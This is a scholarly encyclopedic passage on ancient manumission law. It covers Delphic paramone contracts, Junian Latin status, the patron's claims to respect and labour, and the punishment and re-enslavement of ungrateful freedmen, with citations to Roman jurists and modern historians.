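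Later rulings closed some of the gaps. Antoninus Pius treated an heir who came to court but refused to free the slave as if he had been absent. Another decree protected the patron's rights of people who were away for a good reason. One gap remained when the heir hid but the legatee who was supposed to free the slave appeared. The legatee could not free the slave because he did not yet own him, and the decree did not apply. Paul advised petitioning the emperor.

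Children also fared better under trusts. Ulpian held that a child was free if its mother could already have demanded her own freedom when it was born, whether or not she had done so. He says slaves asked late or never asked because of neglect, timidity, ignorance of their rights, or the rank of the people who were supposed to free them. In one case, Caecilius had pledged a slave woman to a creditor and left a trust for her to be freed once the debt was paid. His heirs did not pay, and the creditor sold the children she had in the meantime. The emperors ordered that the buyer be refunded and the children go free. But this help covered only delays that the testator had not intended. If he had set a condition or a date himself, a child born before then had no more claim than the child of a statuliber.

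### Conditional release at Delphi

Greek owners also kept some control over the slaves they freed. At Delphi, inscriptions from about 200 BC to AD 100 record more than 1,200 manumissions as sales to the god Apollo. The slave supplied the money, and the owner sold him to the god on condition that he be free. In about a third of these sales, a clause called *paramone* ("remaining") required the freed person to stay in the former owner's service, usually until the owner died.

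In one contract, a boy named Agathokles was sold for five minas (500 drachmae). He had to remain with his owner, Mnasimachos, until Mnasimachos died. If the boy failed to do so, Mnasimachos could punish him however he liked. Agathokles would be free once he had buried his master. Another owner, Euphrosyna, took no payment for a woman called Aphrodeisia and could punish her in any way except by selling her.

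Historians have usually held that the sale freed such people at once and that they served as free or half-free people. Zelnick-Abramovitz describes them as servile towards the former owner but free towards everyone else. Sosin (2015), in *Manumission with Paramone*, argues instead that they remained slaves until the service ended. He reads the Greek phrase about freedom as a term of the sale that somebody had to carry out later, as a lease binds a tenant to pay future rent. Several dozen contracts also cancelled the sale if the person failed to stay. He also asks why Euphrosyna's contract would have forbidden her to sell Aphrodeisia if Aphrodeisia was already free.

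His reading fits well with the contracts for Agathokles and Aphrodeisia, both of which say the person "shall be free" after the owner's death. It fits less well with contracts under which the person could buy an early end to the service or take a dispute to arbitration, since either step seems to require someone who could act in law. The practice may not have been uniform over three centuries.

If Sosin is right, a person under paramone was much like a statuliber, a slave with a fixed route to freedom. On the usual view the two were quite different, because a statuliber was still a slave while working for freedom and a person under paramone kept working after being freed. The timing also differed, since service at Delphi normally ended when the master died, while a statuliber's waiting period began then.

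Hopkins used the Delphi inscriptions to study the price of freedom. According to Koops, he found that slaves there paid a growing premium for full freedom, which he linked to rising prices as markets became more connected. He also found signs that slaves had their own savings, much like the Roman peculium. Women make up just over 60 percent of the people freed in these records, according to Attalus, an online collection of translated sources. Attalus also cites C. W. Tucker's estimate that an adult woman paid three to five minas on average, about a fifth less than a man. The inscriptions give no firm ages, so they cannot show how much of a slave's working life had passed before the owner agreed to sell.

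## Informal release and the status of Junian Latins

A Roman owner could release a slave without a magistrate or a will, by writing the slave a letter or declaring him free in front of friends. Gaius, in Poste's translation, adds release at a banquet. Until the statute known as the *lex Iunia* changed the rule, a person released this way was legally still a slave. His earnings belonged to his owner as peculium, and any children of a woman in this position were the owner's slaves.

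The praetor gave informally freed slaves some protection. If an owner went to court to reclaim the slave, the praetor blocked the claim. The slave could then go on living "in freedom", as the jurists put it, but he had no right to keep what he acquired. In *Junian Latinity in the Roman Empire*, edited by López Barja, Masi Doria and Roth (2023), Luigi Pellecchi notes that the praetor refused his protection in some cases. These may have included releases that harmed a co-owner of the slave or a creditor who held him as security.

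A letter from Cicero to his friend Atticus in 50 BC (Att. 7.2.8) shows how insecure informal freedom might be. Two freedmen had deserted Cicero's son. One was Chrysippus, whom Cicero had liked for his bit of learning. Cicero wrote that he could overlook their thefts but not their desertion, and that he would treat the pair as never freed. He cited a praetor called Drusus, who had done the same to a man who refused to repeat an oath once he was free. He added that nobody had been present who could properly claim the two men's freedom.

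Cicero was apparently referring to the third party, who laid the rod on the slave in a formal manumission. If so, the two had had some sort of ceremony, and Cicero was using a fault in it to reduce their release to an informal one. He evidently did not expect a praetor to stop him, though the letter does not record whether anyone tried.

### Free in life, a slave at death

The *lex Iunia* gave informally freed slaves a legal freedom of their own. Its drafter modelled their status on that of the Latin colonists, Romans who had given up their citizenship to settle in colonies of lower rank. Courts had to treat an informally freed slave as if he were a freeborn Roman who had left for such a colony, although Rome had founded none in this way for over a century. Romans called the new class Junian Latins.

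This fiction would have cost patrons money, as Gaius explains (3.56, translated in Poste's 1904 *Gai Institutiones or Institutes of Roman Law*). A Latin died free, so he left no peculium for an owner to collect, and a Latin colonist had no patron with a claim on his estate. The law's drafter therefore added that a Junian Latin's goods went to the person who had freed him, as if the law did not exist. The patron took everything, whereas from a citizen freedman he could often claim only a share. Justinian's *Institutes* (3.7.4) later described these Latins as losing their life and their freedom with the same last breath.

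A Junian Latin could own property, trade and make contracts. He could not make a will or be appointed guardian in someone else's. He could not take an inheritance or legacy directly, though a testator could leave him something in trust. If a citizen's will named him as heir or legatee, he had a hundred days to become a citizen, or the gift went to the treasury.

A Latin's children had no claim to his estate, which went to his patron. The patron could pass on this claim much like other property. If one owner had held three-quarters of a slave and another a quarter, they divided his goods in those proportions when he died a Latin, whereas the patrons of a citizen freedman took equal shares. An outsider whom the patron had made his heir could also take a Latin's goods, but in AD 42 the senate put the patron's children ahead of outsiders unless the patron had disinherited them by name.

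Junian Latin status also covered people whose owners had used a proper form but broken some other rule. A slave under thirty became a Latin if his owner freed him without going to the council. So did a slave whose owner lacked full title, such as a buyer who had skipped the formal conveyance and had not yet possessed the slave for a year. Claudius later gave Latin status to sick slaves whom their owners had abandoned.

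### The date of the law

Historians usually date the *lex Iunia* to 17 BC or AD 19. The name *lex Iunia Norbana* in Justinian's *Institutes* supports AD 19, when a Junius and a Norbanus were consuls together. All other sources call the law simply the *lex Iunia*, and Theodor Mommsen suspected that Justinian's compilers had added the second name. Pellecchi replies that the jurists regularly shortened the names of other Junian laws in the same way.

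The wording of the *lex Aelia Sentia* of AD 4 also favours the later date. It provided that a slave under thirty whose master freed him by will should count as someone living in freedom by his master's wish, which was the old condition that depended on the praetor. If Junian Latins had already existed, the drafter could have named them. On the other hand, Gaius writes that people became Latins under the *lex Aelia Sentia*, which suggests that the status was older. Pellecchi answers that the *lex Iunia* came later and absorbed the earlier rules, so that Gaius, writing more than a century afterwards, no longer distinguished between the two.

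López Barja prefers an earlier date. He connects the law with the late Republic's free grain distributions at Rome, which encouraged owners to free slaves informally. To keep the law's double name, he has to attribute it to two tribunes whom no source records. AD 19 seems the better guess because it does not require unrecorded officials, although Pellecchi himself thinks the question cannot be settled. If Pellecchi is right about the order of the laws, people whom the rules of AD 4 kept from citizenship had to rely on the praetor for another fifteen years.

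### The ways to become a citizen

The most direct way for a Junian Latin to become a citizen was a second manumission, this time by the rod, the census or a will. The Latin had to be over thirty, and whoever repeated the manumission became his patron. If one person had owned him in practice while another held the formal title, only the holder of the formal title could repeat it. A patron who agreed could no longer count on inheriting the whole estate, because a citizen freedman could make a will and his children could reduce or exclude the patron's claim. This possible loss is one reason to take seriously Roth's suggestion that patrons charged for the second manumission.

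A Latin could also become a citizen without his patron's consent, through marriage and a child. He had to marry a Roman citizen or another Latin before at least seven adult citizen witnesses, and declare that he was doing so under the *lex Aelia Sentia*. When a child of the marriage turned one, the father proved the case to the praetor or the provincial governor. He then became a citizen, as did his wife and child if they were Latins. If he died first, his wife could prove the case, and after her the child's guardians or eventually the child. Many Roman infants died before their first birthday, so a couple might have to wait for another child to reach that age.

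L. Venidius Ennychus of Herculaneum took this route. The eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 buried his wax tablets, which Giuseppe Camodeca has since published. In July AD 60, Ennychus formally declared the birth of a daughter by his wife, Livia Acte. The town council supported his case after the girl turned one, and in March 62 the praetor at Rome recognised the family's claim. According to Gaius, only Latins freed before the age of thirty could use this route until the senate widened the rule in the early 70s. Ennychus was therefore presumably under thirty when his owner freed him.

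Emperors and the senate also offered citizenship in return for services to the city of Rome:

| Source of the rule | What the Latin had to do |
|---|---|
| *lex Visellia*, AD 24 | Serve six years in the watch, which fought fires and patrolled at night (later reportedly three) |
| Claudius | Build a ship that held 10,000 *modii* of grain, about 67 tonnes, and import grain with it for six years |
| Nero | Own at least 200,000 sesterces and spend at least half of it on a house in Rome |
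| Trajan | Run a mill for three years that ground at least 100 measures of wheat a day |

Apart from service in the watch, these offers suited people with capital. A Latin with 200,000 sesterces had reason to accept even Nero's seemingly steep terms, because his patron would otherwise take the whole sum at the Latin's death. Women could not join the watch, and the other offers were aimed mainly at men, so most women depended on a child, a willing patron or the emperor for citizenship.

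The emperor could grant citizenship to anyone, but the petitioner needed a well-placed friend. Early in Trajan's reign, the senator Pliny the Younger asked him for full citizenship for Hedia and Antonia Harmeris, freedwomen of Antonia Maximilla, and stated that he was asking at their patron's request (Ep. 10.5). The patron's consent mattered because, under a rule of Trajan's, a Latin who obtained citizenship without his patron's knowledge or consent lived as a citizen but died as a Latin, so his children, though freeborn citizens, could not inherit from him. Hadrian softened the rule by letting such a person gain full citizenship afterwards through a one-year-old child.

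Pliny made his second request while governing Bithynia, in what is now northern Turkey (Ep. 10.104). Valerius Paulinus had left Pliny the rights over his Latins, apparently passing over his own son. Pliny asked Trajan to make three of them citizens, Valerius Astraeus, Valerius Dionysius and Valerius Aper, saying it would be immodest to ask for all of them at once. Trajan agreed and promised to do the same for the others when Pliny asked. The request was generous, because Pliny was giving up a claim to the three men's estates. The others had to wait until he wrote again, and if one of them died first, his children would get nothing.

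### How many Junian Latins there were

No ancient source records how many Junian Latins there were. Paul Weaver argued in 1997 that they formed a "black hole" in Roman history, a huge group that historians could hardly see. He was thinking mainly of the epitaphs of Rome, which commemorate many freed children. Because these children were freed before the age of thirty, they could be citizens only if a council had approved each release. Beryl Rawson, who had discussed the same epitaphs in 1966, thought it unlikely that all the children were Latins, since the stones show no difference between classes of private freedmen. Weaver replied that the stones would look the same whether or not the children were Latins. Historians had treated the three-part Roman name as proof of citizenship, but he thought it showed only that a person was free.

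Weaver seems right about the names. Estela García Fernández, also writing in López Barja and colleagues, gives the example of T. Minucius Meleager, a freedman from southern Spain. He could have been a Roman citizen, a Junian Latin or a Latin of his home town, and nothing on the stone shows which. Some people did not know their own status. Gaius explains what happened when a Roman citizen married a Latin freedwoman, believing he was a Latin too.

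Koops does not count Latins, but he observes that the jurists applied the formal requirements strictly to slaves under thirty and very leniently above that age. This supports Weaver's argument, because many of the former slaves in Alföldy's epitaphs were freed before thirty. However, the epitaphs over-represent people who died young, so they would overstate the proportion freed before that age. The approving council sat for only one day at each provincial assize, which also suggests that it heard few cases. An owner who lived days away from a magistrate had good reason to free a slave by letter instead.

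López Barja's long list of laws on Junian Latins shows that emperors kept legislating on the subject, though a rule about wealthy shipowners or house-builders need not have affected many people. Justinian's abolition of the status also distorted the record, because his compilers had no use for old rulings about it. The legal evidence now comes mainly from three introductory handbooks, and the fullest, by Gaius, has a gap where he turns to the Latins.

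Junian Latins were probably common, but nobody can show that they outnumbered citizen freedmen. Moses Finley called it an "astonishing rule" that Roman manumission brought citizenship, but if Weaver was right, the rule applied to only some of the people Romans freed.

### Trap, probation or compromise

A. J. B. Sirks has argued that the *lex Iunia* mainly served owners. They could go on profiting from a Latin's work as they had when he was a slave, and he was more useful to them in business because he could deal with outsiders in his own name. A senator could trade through him in fields that law or custom closed to senators. When the Latin died, all his property went to the patron. In the fifth century, the Christian writer Salvian condemned masters who let such people live as free but wanted them to have nothing when they died.

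It is unclear whether patrons could demand work from Junian Latins. Citizen freedmen often swore to give their patron a number of days' labour, but no ancient text records whether Junian Latins did. López Barja and Sirks consider it likely or at least possible that they did, while Wolfgang Waldstein and Pellecchi consider such duties incompatible with Latin status. If Waldstein and Pellecchi are right, a patron who wanted a Latin to work for him had to rely on other pressure, such as the prospect of a second manumission.

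In 1998 López Barja described Latin status as "a test period before definitely granting Roman citizenship". Owners could free a slave first and decide later whether he deserved citizenship. Mouritsen similarly writes of a ranking in which former slaves rose by merit. This fits the second manumission, by which a patron could make a Latin a citizen, but the patron was a poor judge of merit because he stood to lose money whenever a Latin gained citizenship. Latins could also become citizens when a child of theirs turned one, which proved nothing about the father's character, or by importing grain as shipowners.

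Pellecchi sees the law as a benefit for the freed, with a clause added to protect patrons. He relies on Gaius, who says the drafter wanted to keep a favour to the freed from harming their patrons. An owner who had granted only informal freedom had never expected to give up the freed person's estate. Pellecchi also points to the rule on one-year-old children, which let a Latin escape the patron's claim without his permission. A law written mainly for patrons would hardly have allowed this, though Pellecchi thinks the state had its own reason to allow it, which was to increase the population.

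Gaius wrote more than a century after the law, so his account of its purpose may be a lawyer's reconstruction. Even so, Pellecchi's reading explains more of the rules than the other two. The law left Latins better off, since their freedom no longer depended on a praetor and their children were born free. But for a childless Latin with little money and an unwilling patron, the outcome was close to the one Sirks describes.

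### Surrendered enemies and the reform of 531

Freed slaves with certain punishments on their record had even fewer rights, however their owners had freed them. The *lex Aelia Sentia* classed them as surrendered enemies (*dediticii*). They could not take anything under a will, even through a trust. Whether they could make a will was disputed, but Gaius found it incredible that the legislator had meant to give that power to the lowest class of freedmen. When one of them died, the patron took the estate as he would have taken a citizen freedman's or a Latin's, depending on which the person would have been without the offence.

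Marriage did not help them gain citizenship either. If a Roman citizen married a woman of this class believing she was a citizen, he could have the mistake recognised and their child became a citizen, but she did not. If the authorities sold one of these freedmen back into slavery for living too near Rome, his new owner was forbidden to free him. If the owner did so anyway, the freedman became a slave of the Roman people.

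Both classes had dwindled by the sixth century. Simon Corcoran, in the same collective volume, suggests that Constantine had already weakened Junian Latinity two centuries earlier by making it easier to free slaves in church. Justinian first abolished the class of surrendered enemies, then Latin status in AD 531. He kept release by letter and before friends, but required five witnesses and made the freed person a citizen. The law teacher Theophilus counted this among Justinian's finest reforms. From then on, any validly freed slave became a Roman citizen, whatever their age.

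## The duty of respect and how it was enforced

A freedman who had become a full citizen still owed *obsequium*, or respect and deference, to his patron, the person who had freed him. Perry (2013), in *The Patron-Freedwoman Relationship in Roman Law*, notes that modern scholars use the word as a blanket term for many duties and prohibitions. Historians disagree about whether it was a legal duty. Sciortino (2022), in *Un'ipotesi sulla revoca della donazione per ingratitudine del liberto*, treats it as a moral duty that stood beside the patron's legal claims to labour and to the freedman's estate. Wolfgang Waldstein thought it became a legal duty only in late antiquity. These views differ less than they seem to, because under any of them a freedman who ignored the duty could end up in court.

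Patrons at first relied on custom and on whatever they had made the slave promise. Ulpian (D. 38.2.1), drawing on the Republican jurist Servius, says that they used to make very harsh demands in return for freedom. Around 118 BC the praetor Rutilius announced that he would enforce only claims for promised labour and for partnership. Under the partnership, the patron could claim a share of the freedman's property if the freedman failed to show him respect. Carla Masi Doria concludes that a freedman could in effect choose between deferring to his patron and splitting his earnings with him, a view Schiavo (2022) follows in *Sulla revocatio in servitutem dei liberti ingrati in alcuni rescritti tardoclassici*. According to Perry, jurists had stopped recognising such partnerships by the end of the Republic.

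### Lawsuits against a patron

Most of the definite rules concerned lawsuits. A freedman needed the praetor's permission to summon his patron to court, and Gaius (4.46) gives the penalty for summoning him without it as 10,000 sesterces. He could not bring a criminal charge against the patron or testify against him, even under compulsion. He also could not bring a civil action that would disgrace the patron, such as a claim for fraud.

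A freedman also could not use the standard defences of fraud, force or fear when his patron sued him. If the freedman sued for an ordinary debt and won, the patron had to pay only as much as he could afford. In one case a patroness had taken possession of an estate on behalf of her unborn child, and her freedman alleged that she had done so fraudulently. Ulpian held that the court should not hear him, since he could not accuse her of fraud.

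These privileges belonged to the patron personally. He kept them when he appeared in court for someone else, but a person who appeared for him did not share them. A freedman's heir could sue the patron as freely as any stranger could.

Parents had the same protection as patrons, and the Digest deals with both under one title (D. 37.15), which Scott translates in *The Civil Law*. Julian held that neither a parent nor a patron could face an action for fraud or insult, even if he sent a representative to the trial. A defendant who lost through a representative escaped the formal disgrace that the praetor's edict attached to such judgments, but Julian thought public opinion would disgrace him anyway. Ulpian wrote that a father and a patron should always appear honourable and sacred to a son and a freedman. But Tryphoninus held that a father who released his son from his legal power, unlike a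 patron who freed a slave, could not demand services in return, because children owed their parents affection instead.

The duty was vaguer outside the courts. The jurist Paul called a freedman ungrateful if he failed to show his patron respect, or if he refused to manage the patron's property or act as guardian to the patron's children (D. 37.14.19). A freedman also had to support a patron who fell into poverty.

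But deference did not require a freedman to give up his living. Ulpian held that patrons should not forbid their freedmen to do lawful business, and Scaevola allowed a freedman to compete with his patron in the same trade and the same colony. Papinian held that a freedwoman was not ungrateful for practising her trade against her patroness's wishes. Perry points out that this is the only surviving legal text on *obsequium* that explicitly mentions a woman's conduct.

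### Scolding, striking and flogging

Romans could sue for insult (*iniuria*) over a blow, public abuse or some other injury to their honour. A freedman could sue his patron only if the insult was grave, and Ulpian's example was a patron who had treated him like a slave (D. 47.10.7.2). The praetor was not to listen to someone who had been a slave yesterday and was free today if he complained that his master (Ulpian still calls the patron *dominus* here) had abused him, struck him lightly or corrected him. But Ulpian thought it entirely fair for the praetor to help if the patron had flogged the freedman, beaten him with rods or wounded him seriously.

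The rule therefore let a patron do things to a free person that no other citizen could. It permitted verbal abuse (*convicium*), meaning loud, public shouting intended to disgrace someone, which jurists otherwise counted as an insult.

A husband could sue in his own name when someone insulted his wife, so Marcellus allowed a freedwoman's husband to sue her patron (D. 47.10.11.7). Ulpian found this too broad and asked why a patron should not mildly punish or scold even a married freedwoman, as long as he avoided lewd language. If the same patron had also freed the husband, the husband could not sue at all. In the next passage, Ulpian let a freedman's wife sue in her own name over an insult to her husband, so some couples had an indirect remedy.

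Ulpian expressly forbids lewd language only in the passage on married freedwomen. Perry infers that Ulpian was protecting the husband's honour more than the woman's. This fits the passage, since the lawsuit was the husband's to bring, but one jurist's note is limited evidence for it.

### Marriage to the patron

Freedwomen often married their patrons. A patron could not force a woman he had already freed to marry him, but he could make an enslaved woman swear to marry him as a condition of her freedom, provided he intended the marriage. Perry says that a woman freed on these terms returned to slavery if she did not marry him within six months.

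Augustus's marriage legislation declared that a freedwoman married to her patron had no power to divorce him. Ulpian (D. 24.2.11) explains that the law could not undo a separation that had already happened, but it stopped her from marrying anyone else for as long as the patron still wanted her as his wife. Ulpian inferred that he no longer wanted her if he got engaged to another woman or took a concubine.

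The jurists feared that a slave woman might promise to marry her owner to gain her freedom and then leave him. Marcellus therefore denied this protection to a man who had freed his wife because a trust obliged him to, since he had only given her the freedom he owed her. However, some jurists applied the restriction even where trickery was not a concern. Capture by an enemy normally ended a Roman's marriage, but they held that the respect due to a patron kept his freedwoman married to him after his capture.

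Ulpian wanted to treat concubines, who lived with a man in a recognised union short of marriage, the same way. He thought a concubine who left her patron against his will should lose the right to marry. He added that a patron acted more honourably by keeping his freedwoman as a concubine than by marrying her (D. 25.7.1). A freedwoman who had not been in such a union could marry without her patron's consent, and a patron who made her swear never to marry lost his rights over her.

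### The charge of ingratitude

The *lex Aelia Sentia* of AD 4, which set the age limits on manumission, probably also created the charge of ingratitude. Manlio Sargenti doubted this, arguing that the statute merely restated the duty of respect and that a true charge developed only in the third century. Bisio (2022) answers in *Aspetti procedurali dell'accusatio ingrati liberti tra I e III secolo d.C* that the statute specified who could accuse. According to Paul, it allowed a patron's son and heir to accuse the freedman, but not the heir's own heir (D. 50.16.70). Bisio also cites papyri of AD 115 and 133 in which provincial governors dealt with disputes between patrons and freedmen. His case is convincing, mainly because Paul's rule would have been pointless without a charge to bring.

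A freedman who had paid for his freedom could still be accused of ingratitude. Marcellus considered the case of Titius, who had bought a slave boy and many years later ordered his sale, but then gave in to pleas and freed him for a price. Marcellus held that Titius's son and heir could accuse the freedman, because freedom was still a benefit even if Titius had charged for it (D. 37.15.3). But a man who took on someone else's slave only in order to free him could not bring the charge, because he had merely lent his help.

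In AD 224 the emperor Alexander Severus applied the same idea to Augustinus, a slave whose buyer had bought him with Augustinus's own money and then freed him. The buyer was his patron but could not demand labour from him or have him punished for ingratitude. This gave slaves with savings another reason to buy their freedom through a third party instead of paying their masters directly.

The oldest penalty on record is banishment beyond the hundredth milestone from Rome, about 150 kilometres away. By the early third century, governors used a graded scale of punishments. Ulpian advised them to punish a simple failure of duty lightly and to warn the freedman that a second complaint would bring a harsher punishment (D. 37.14.1). Insult or abuse deserved temporary exile. A freedman who attacked his patron, set an informer on him or harassed him with a lawsuit went to the mines. Modestinus adds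 that governors sometimes gave the patron part of the freedman's property, or had the freedman beaten and then let him go (D. 37.14.7.1). A patron could ask a governor to have his freedman beaten, but could face a lawsuit for insult if he flogged the man himself.

Some freedmen lost their freedom. The emperor Claudius ruled that a freedman who had prompted informers to challenge his patron's status should become that patron's slave again (D. 37.14.5). The biographer Suetonius writes more broadly that Claudius re-enslaved ungrateful freedmen whose patrons complained of them. That cannot have become the general rule, because the senate was still asking for such a rule a few years later.

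### The senate debate of AD 56

Tacitus reports that in AD 56 the senate discussed the misconduct of freedmen and demanded that patrons be able to revoke the freedom of those who deserved it (*Annals* 13.26–27). The proposal had plenty of support, but the consuls did not dare put it to a vote without the emperor's knowledge, so they wrote to Nero, who consulted a few advisers.

Those in favour complained that freedmen now treated their patrons as equals and even raised their hands against them. An injured patron could only banish the offender beyond the hundredth milestone, which meant sending him to the beaches of Campania, where wealthy Romans took their holidays. Otherwise, patron and freedman had the same rights in court. Supporters argued that it was no great burden for a freedman to keep his liberty by the same obedience that had earned it, and that fear should restrain those whom kindness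 had not improved.

The opponents replied that the guilty few should suffer for their own offences and the rest should keep their rights. They said that freedmen filled the voting districts, the staffs of magistrates and priests, and the city's cohorts, and that many knights and senators descended from them. Separating freedmen from everyone else, they argued, would only show how few freeborn people there were.

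The opponents also argued that owners already had a safeguard. They said Roman tradition provided two kinds of manumission to leave room for second thoughts or a further kindness. A slave whose owner had not freed him by the rod remained, in a sense, tied to slavery. An owner should therefore think carefully before granting something he could not take back. This argument gives some ancient support to López Barja's idea that informal freedom served as a period of probation, although the speakers were arguing a case and had reason to make the system look tidier than it was.

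Nero sided with the opponents and told the senate to consider each patron's complaint individually, without reducing the rights of freedmen in general. Not long afterwards his aunt Domitia lost her rights over her freedman Paris when a court, on Nero's orders, declared him freeborn, which brought Nero discredit. The senate remained harsh, and in the following year it decreed that, if slaves murdered their master, anyone freed by his will who still lived in the household should be punished along with the slaves.

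*The Cost of Ingratitude (2024)*, a chapter on re-enslavement, starts from Nero's answer and argues that the lack of a fixed statutory rule made the freedman's liberty and citizenship precarious. Freedmen could not know in advance which quarrel might lead to re-enslavement, but they would have been worse off under the proposal that Nero rejected, and they were worse off under the law that Constantine eventually made.

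### When re-enslavement became a regular penalty

Historians broadly agree that in AD 56 patrons had no general right to re-enslave freedmen and that Constantine gave them one in the fourth century, but they disagree about the period in between. The main evidence is a ruling by the emperor Commodus, who reigned alone from AD 180 to 192 (D. 25.3.6.1). It concerned freedmen who had insulted or assaulted their patrons, or abandoned them in poverty or illness. Once a patron had proved his complaint, the freedman had to return to his control and serve him. If that did not reform the freedman, a consul or governor sold him at the patron's request and gave the patron the price.

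Sciortino regards this as a general reform. He finds confirmation in Paul's discussion of a freedwoman who knew she had been ungrateful and paid or promised her patron something to avoid re-enslavement (D. 4.2.21). She could not escape the agreement by pleading duress, because she had brought the fear on herself. That ruling makes sense only if re-enslavement was a real threat.

In 1926 Pietro de Francisci argued that re-enslavement remained exceptional until Constantine, and many scholars still follow him. He relied on replies in which Diocletian and his co-emperor Maximian refused to cancel a freed person's liberty. In AD 293 they told Muscia, a woman freed by her master's will, that his daughters could not take away her freedom for showing respect to only one of them. In AD 294 they told a man called Eutychius that a patron could not rescind freedom merely on the pretext that the freedman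 had not shown him respect.

Schiavo reads the same replies as evidence that re-enslavement existed, because if a lack of respect alone was not enough to justify it, something worse, such as insults or blows, presumably was. Her reading fits Eutychius's case, where the emperors specified that this ground alone was not enough. It fits less well with a third reply, also from AD 294, in which they said without qualification that a patron cannot take back the freedom he has given. Schiavo thinks the emperors were responding there to a patron who withheld the document proving a manumission. They did order him to provide it, but their wording sounds like a general principle.

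From Commodus's reign onwards, patrons probably had a regular way to have freedmen re-enslaved, but only for serious offences and after a first attempt at correction. This is not certain, because the wording of Commodus's ruling comes from Justinian's compilers, who might have adapted it.

Constantine went much further in a law usually dated to AD 332 and addressed to the council of Byzacena, in what is now Tunisia. He allowed patrons to take back as slaves any freedmen who behaved arrogantly or committed even a slight offence, whereas Commodus had provided for a sale to someone else. The version in Justinian's Code, from the sixth century, still covered slight offences but required the patron to prove ingratitude before a judge. It added that children born after the re-enslavement would be slaves, but that those born while their parent was free would keep their freedom.

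### A quarrel settled by letter

Patrons and freedmen must have settled many quarrels without a magistrate. Pliny the Younger wrote to his friend Sabinianus, whose freedman had angered him (Ep. 9.21). The freedman had come to Pliny, thrown himself at his feet, wept and begged, and convinced Pliny that he was sorry. Pliny does not say what the freedman had done.

Pliny accepted that Sabinianus had good reason to be angry, but said that mercy was most praiseworthy when anger was most justified. He asked Sabinianus to consider the freedman's youth and tears, and not to torment the man or himself. Pliny had also scolded the freedman sharply and warned him that he would never intercede again. He admitted to Sabinianus that he gave the warning only to frighten the man, and that he might well plead for him again.

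Sabinianus took the freedman back into his home and his affections. Pliny wrote again to thank him and urged him to forgive in future even when nobody interceded (Ep. 9.24).

Neither letter mentions a court. The freedman evidently feared losing his patron's favour and his place in the household, and needed a senator to recover them. Pliny published these letters himself and they show him in a good light, so they are weak evidence of how angry patrons usually behaved. Cicero, by contrast, had treated two freedmen who deserted his son as if he had never freed them.

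### Submission or belonging

Georges Fabre, whose work Mouritsen discusses, considered the freedman of the Republic little better off than a slave. Other historians have also seen the duty of respect as a way of degrading freed people as a group. Perry objects that by the late Republic many freedmen were patrons themselves, and that there were freedmen at every level of wealth. This is a good argument against treating patrons and freedmen as two social classes. But the duty could still have been degrading, since a freedman could owe deference to his patron while demanding it from his own freedmen.

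Andrew Wallace-Hadrill argues instead that the bond helped to bring former slaves into Roman society, with the patron as a kind of sponsor. Jane Gardner adds that a slave had no legal family, so the tie to a citizen household gave a new citizen somewhere to belong. Perry develops this view by pointing to the patron's family name, which the freedman took, and to the rules that applied to both freedmen and children. Parents, like patrons, could act in ways that would have counted as insults between strangers.

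Comparing the patron to a father explains the courtroom rules better than degradation does, because freeborn sons had to follow them too. It explains the punishments less well. A son who insulted or hit his father had to answer to the prefect of the city (D. 37.15.1), but officials did not sell him and give his father the price, as they could with a freedman. Ulpian also justified the patron's right to scold and strike a freedman on the grounds that the freedman had recently been a slave, without mentioning family.

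## Sworn labour services and their limits

A freedman owed his patron respect even without a promise, but he owed labour only if he had promised it. Romans called this labour *operae*, a term the jurist Paul defined as a day's work (D. 38.1.1). Modestinus held that a freedman who had promised nothing could refuse to work for his patron, even if he had worked for him voluntarily for some time (D. 38.1.31). As a rule, only a patron who had freed the slave of his own accord and without payment could ask for the promise.

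### The oath and the day's work

Before freeing a slave, a master could make him swear to work for the master afterwards. The oath had no legal force, because a slave could not bind himself in law. The second-century jurist Venuleius explains that masters asked for it anyway so that the slave would feel bound by religion to swear again once he was free (D. 40.12.44). Some freedmen did not swear again, including a man mentioned in one of Cicero's letters, whom the praetor Drusus treated as never freed.

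The second oath created the debt of labour, as did a *stipulatio*, a formal contract of question and answer. According to Ulpian, the freedman had to swear in return for his freedom, but could do so at once or some time later (D. 38.1.7). Other people could stand surety for him. Children could also owe labour. Ulpian wrote that a patron could usually sue once the child reached puberty, but sometimes earlier, if the child could work as a copyist, an accountant, an actor or a *nomenclator*, who reminded his employer of people's names.

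A freedman owed his sworn labour in whole days. Pomponius held that six hours' work in the morning did not discharge any part of the debt (D. 38.1.3). Celsus applied the same idea to a freedman who had two patrons and had sworn a thousand days' labour to a slave they owned jointly. Each patron could claim five hundred days, not a thousand half-days (D. 38.1.15).

A day's work fell due only when the patron called for it, and the patron could not sue until that day had passed without the work. Gaius thought this followed from the nature of the duty, since it would be absurd to perform a service on a day other than the one the patron wanted (D. 38.1.22). If a freedman swore to give as many days as his patron wished, Celsus held him only to a fair number, reasoning that he had trusted his patron to be reasonable and had not meant to bind himself recklessly (D. 38.1.30).

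### Personal attendance and skilled work

The jurists distinguished personal attendance (*operae officiales*) from skilled work in a trade (*operae fabriles*). Perry notes that they never defined attendance in any detail. Callistratus gives some examples, writing that a freedman who had given up his trade could live with his patron, travel with him or handle his business (D. 38.1.38). Skilled work included painting, copying books, medicine and acting.

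A freedman owed attendance only to his patron, but he could do skilled work, such as painting, for anyone his patron chose. Pomponius held that a freedman who had sworn to serve "my patron or Lucius Titius" could not discharge his obligation by serving Titius (D. 38.1.10). But if a freedman had promised skilled work to his patron or a third party, Julian allowed him to discharge the obligation by working for the third party (D. 38.1.23).

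Ulpian held that when the patron died, the right to skilled work passed to his heir, like a debt of money, but the right to attendance did not (D. 38.1.6). The patron's children had a stronger claim than outside heirs, though the texts differ on how strong. Gaius wrote that if the promise did not mention the children, they could claim the labour only if they inherited from their father. Ulpian let a son claim it without being an heir, provided his father had not disinherited him (D. 38.1.29), though he may have had in mind a promise that named the children. Aristo likened the labour to money lent, and let even an outside heir sue for days of work the freedman had already missed.

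A freedman with two patrons could sometimes work for both at the same time. Gaius describes a copyist who wrote books for one patron while looking after the house of the other, who was travelling with his family (D. 38.1.49). More often the patrons would have competed for his time. Julian discusses patrons in different towns who called for the same freedman at once. He thought they should come to an agreement, because it would be harsh to make a man who owed ten days of labour work five for one patron and pay the other for the remaining five.

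### How the praetor limited the patron's demands

The rule that a patron could claim only the labour a freedman had promised goes back to an edict of about 118 BC, probably by Publius Rutilius Rufus, who later became consul. Perry suggests that before this reform many freedmen went on serving in the same household much as they had as slaves.

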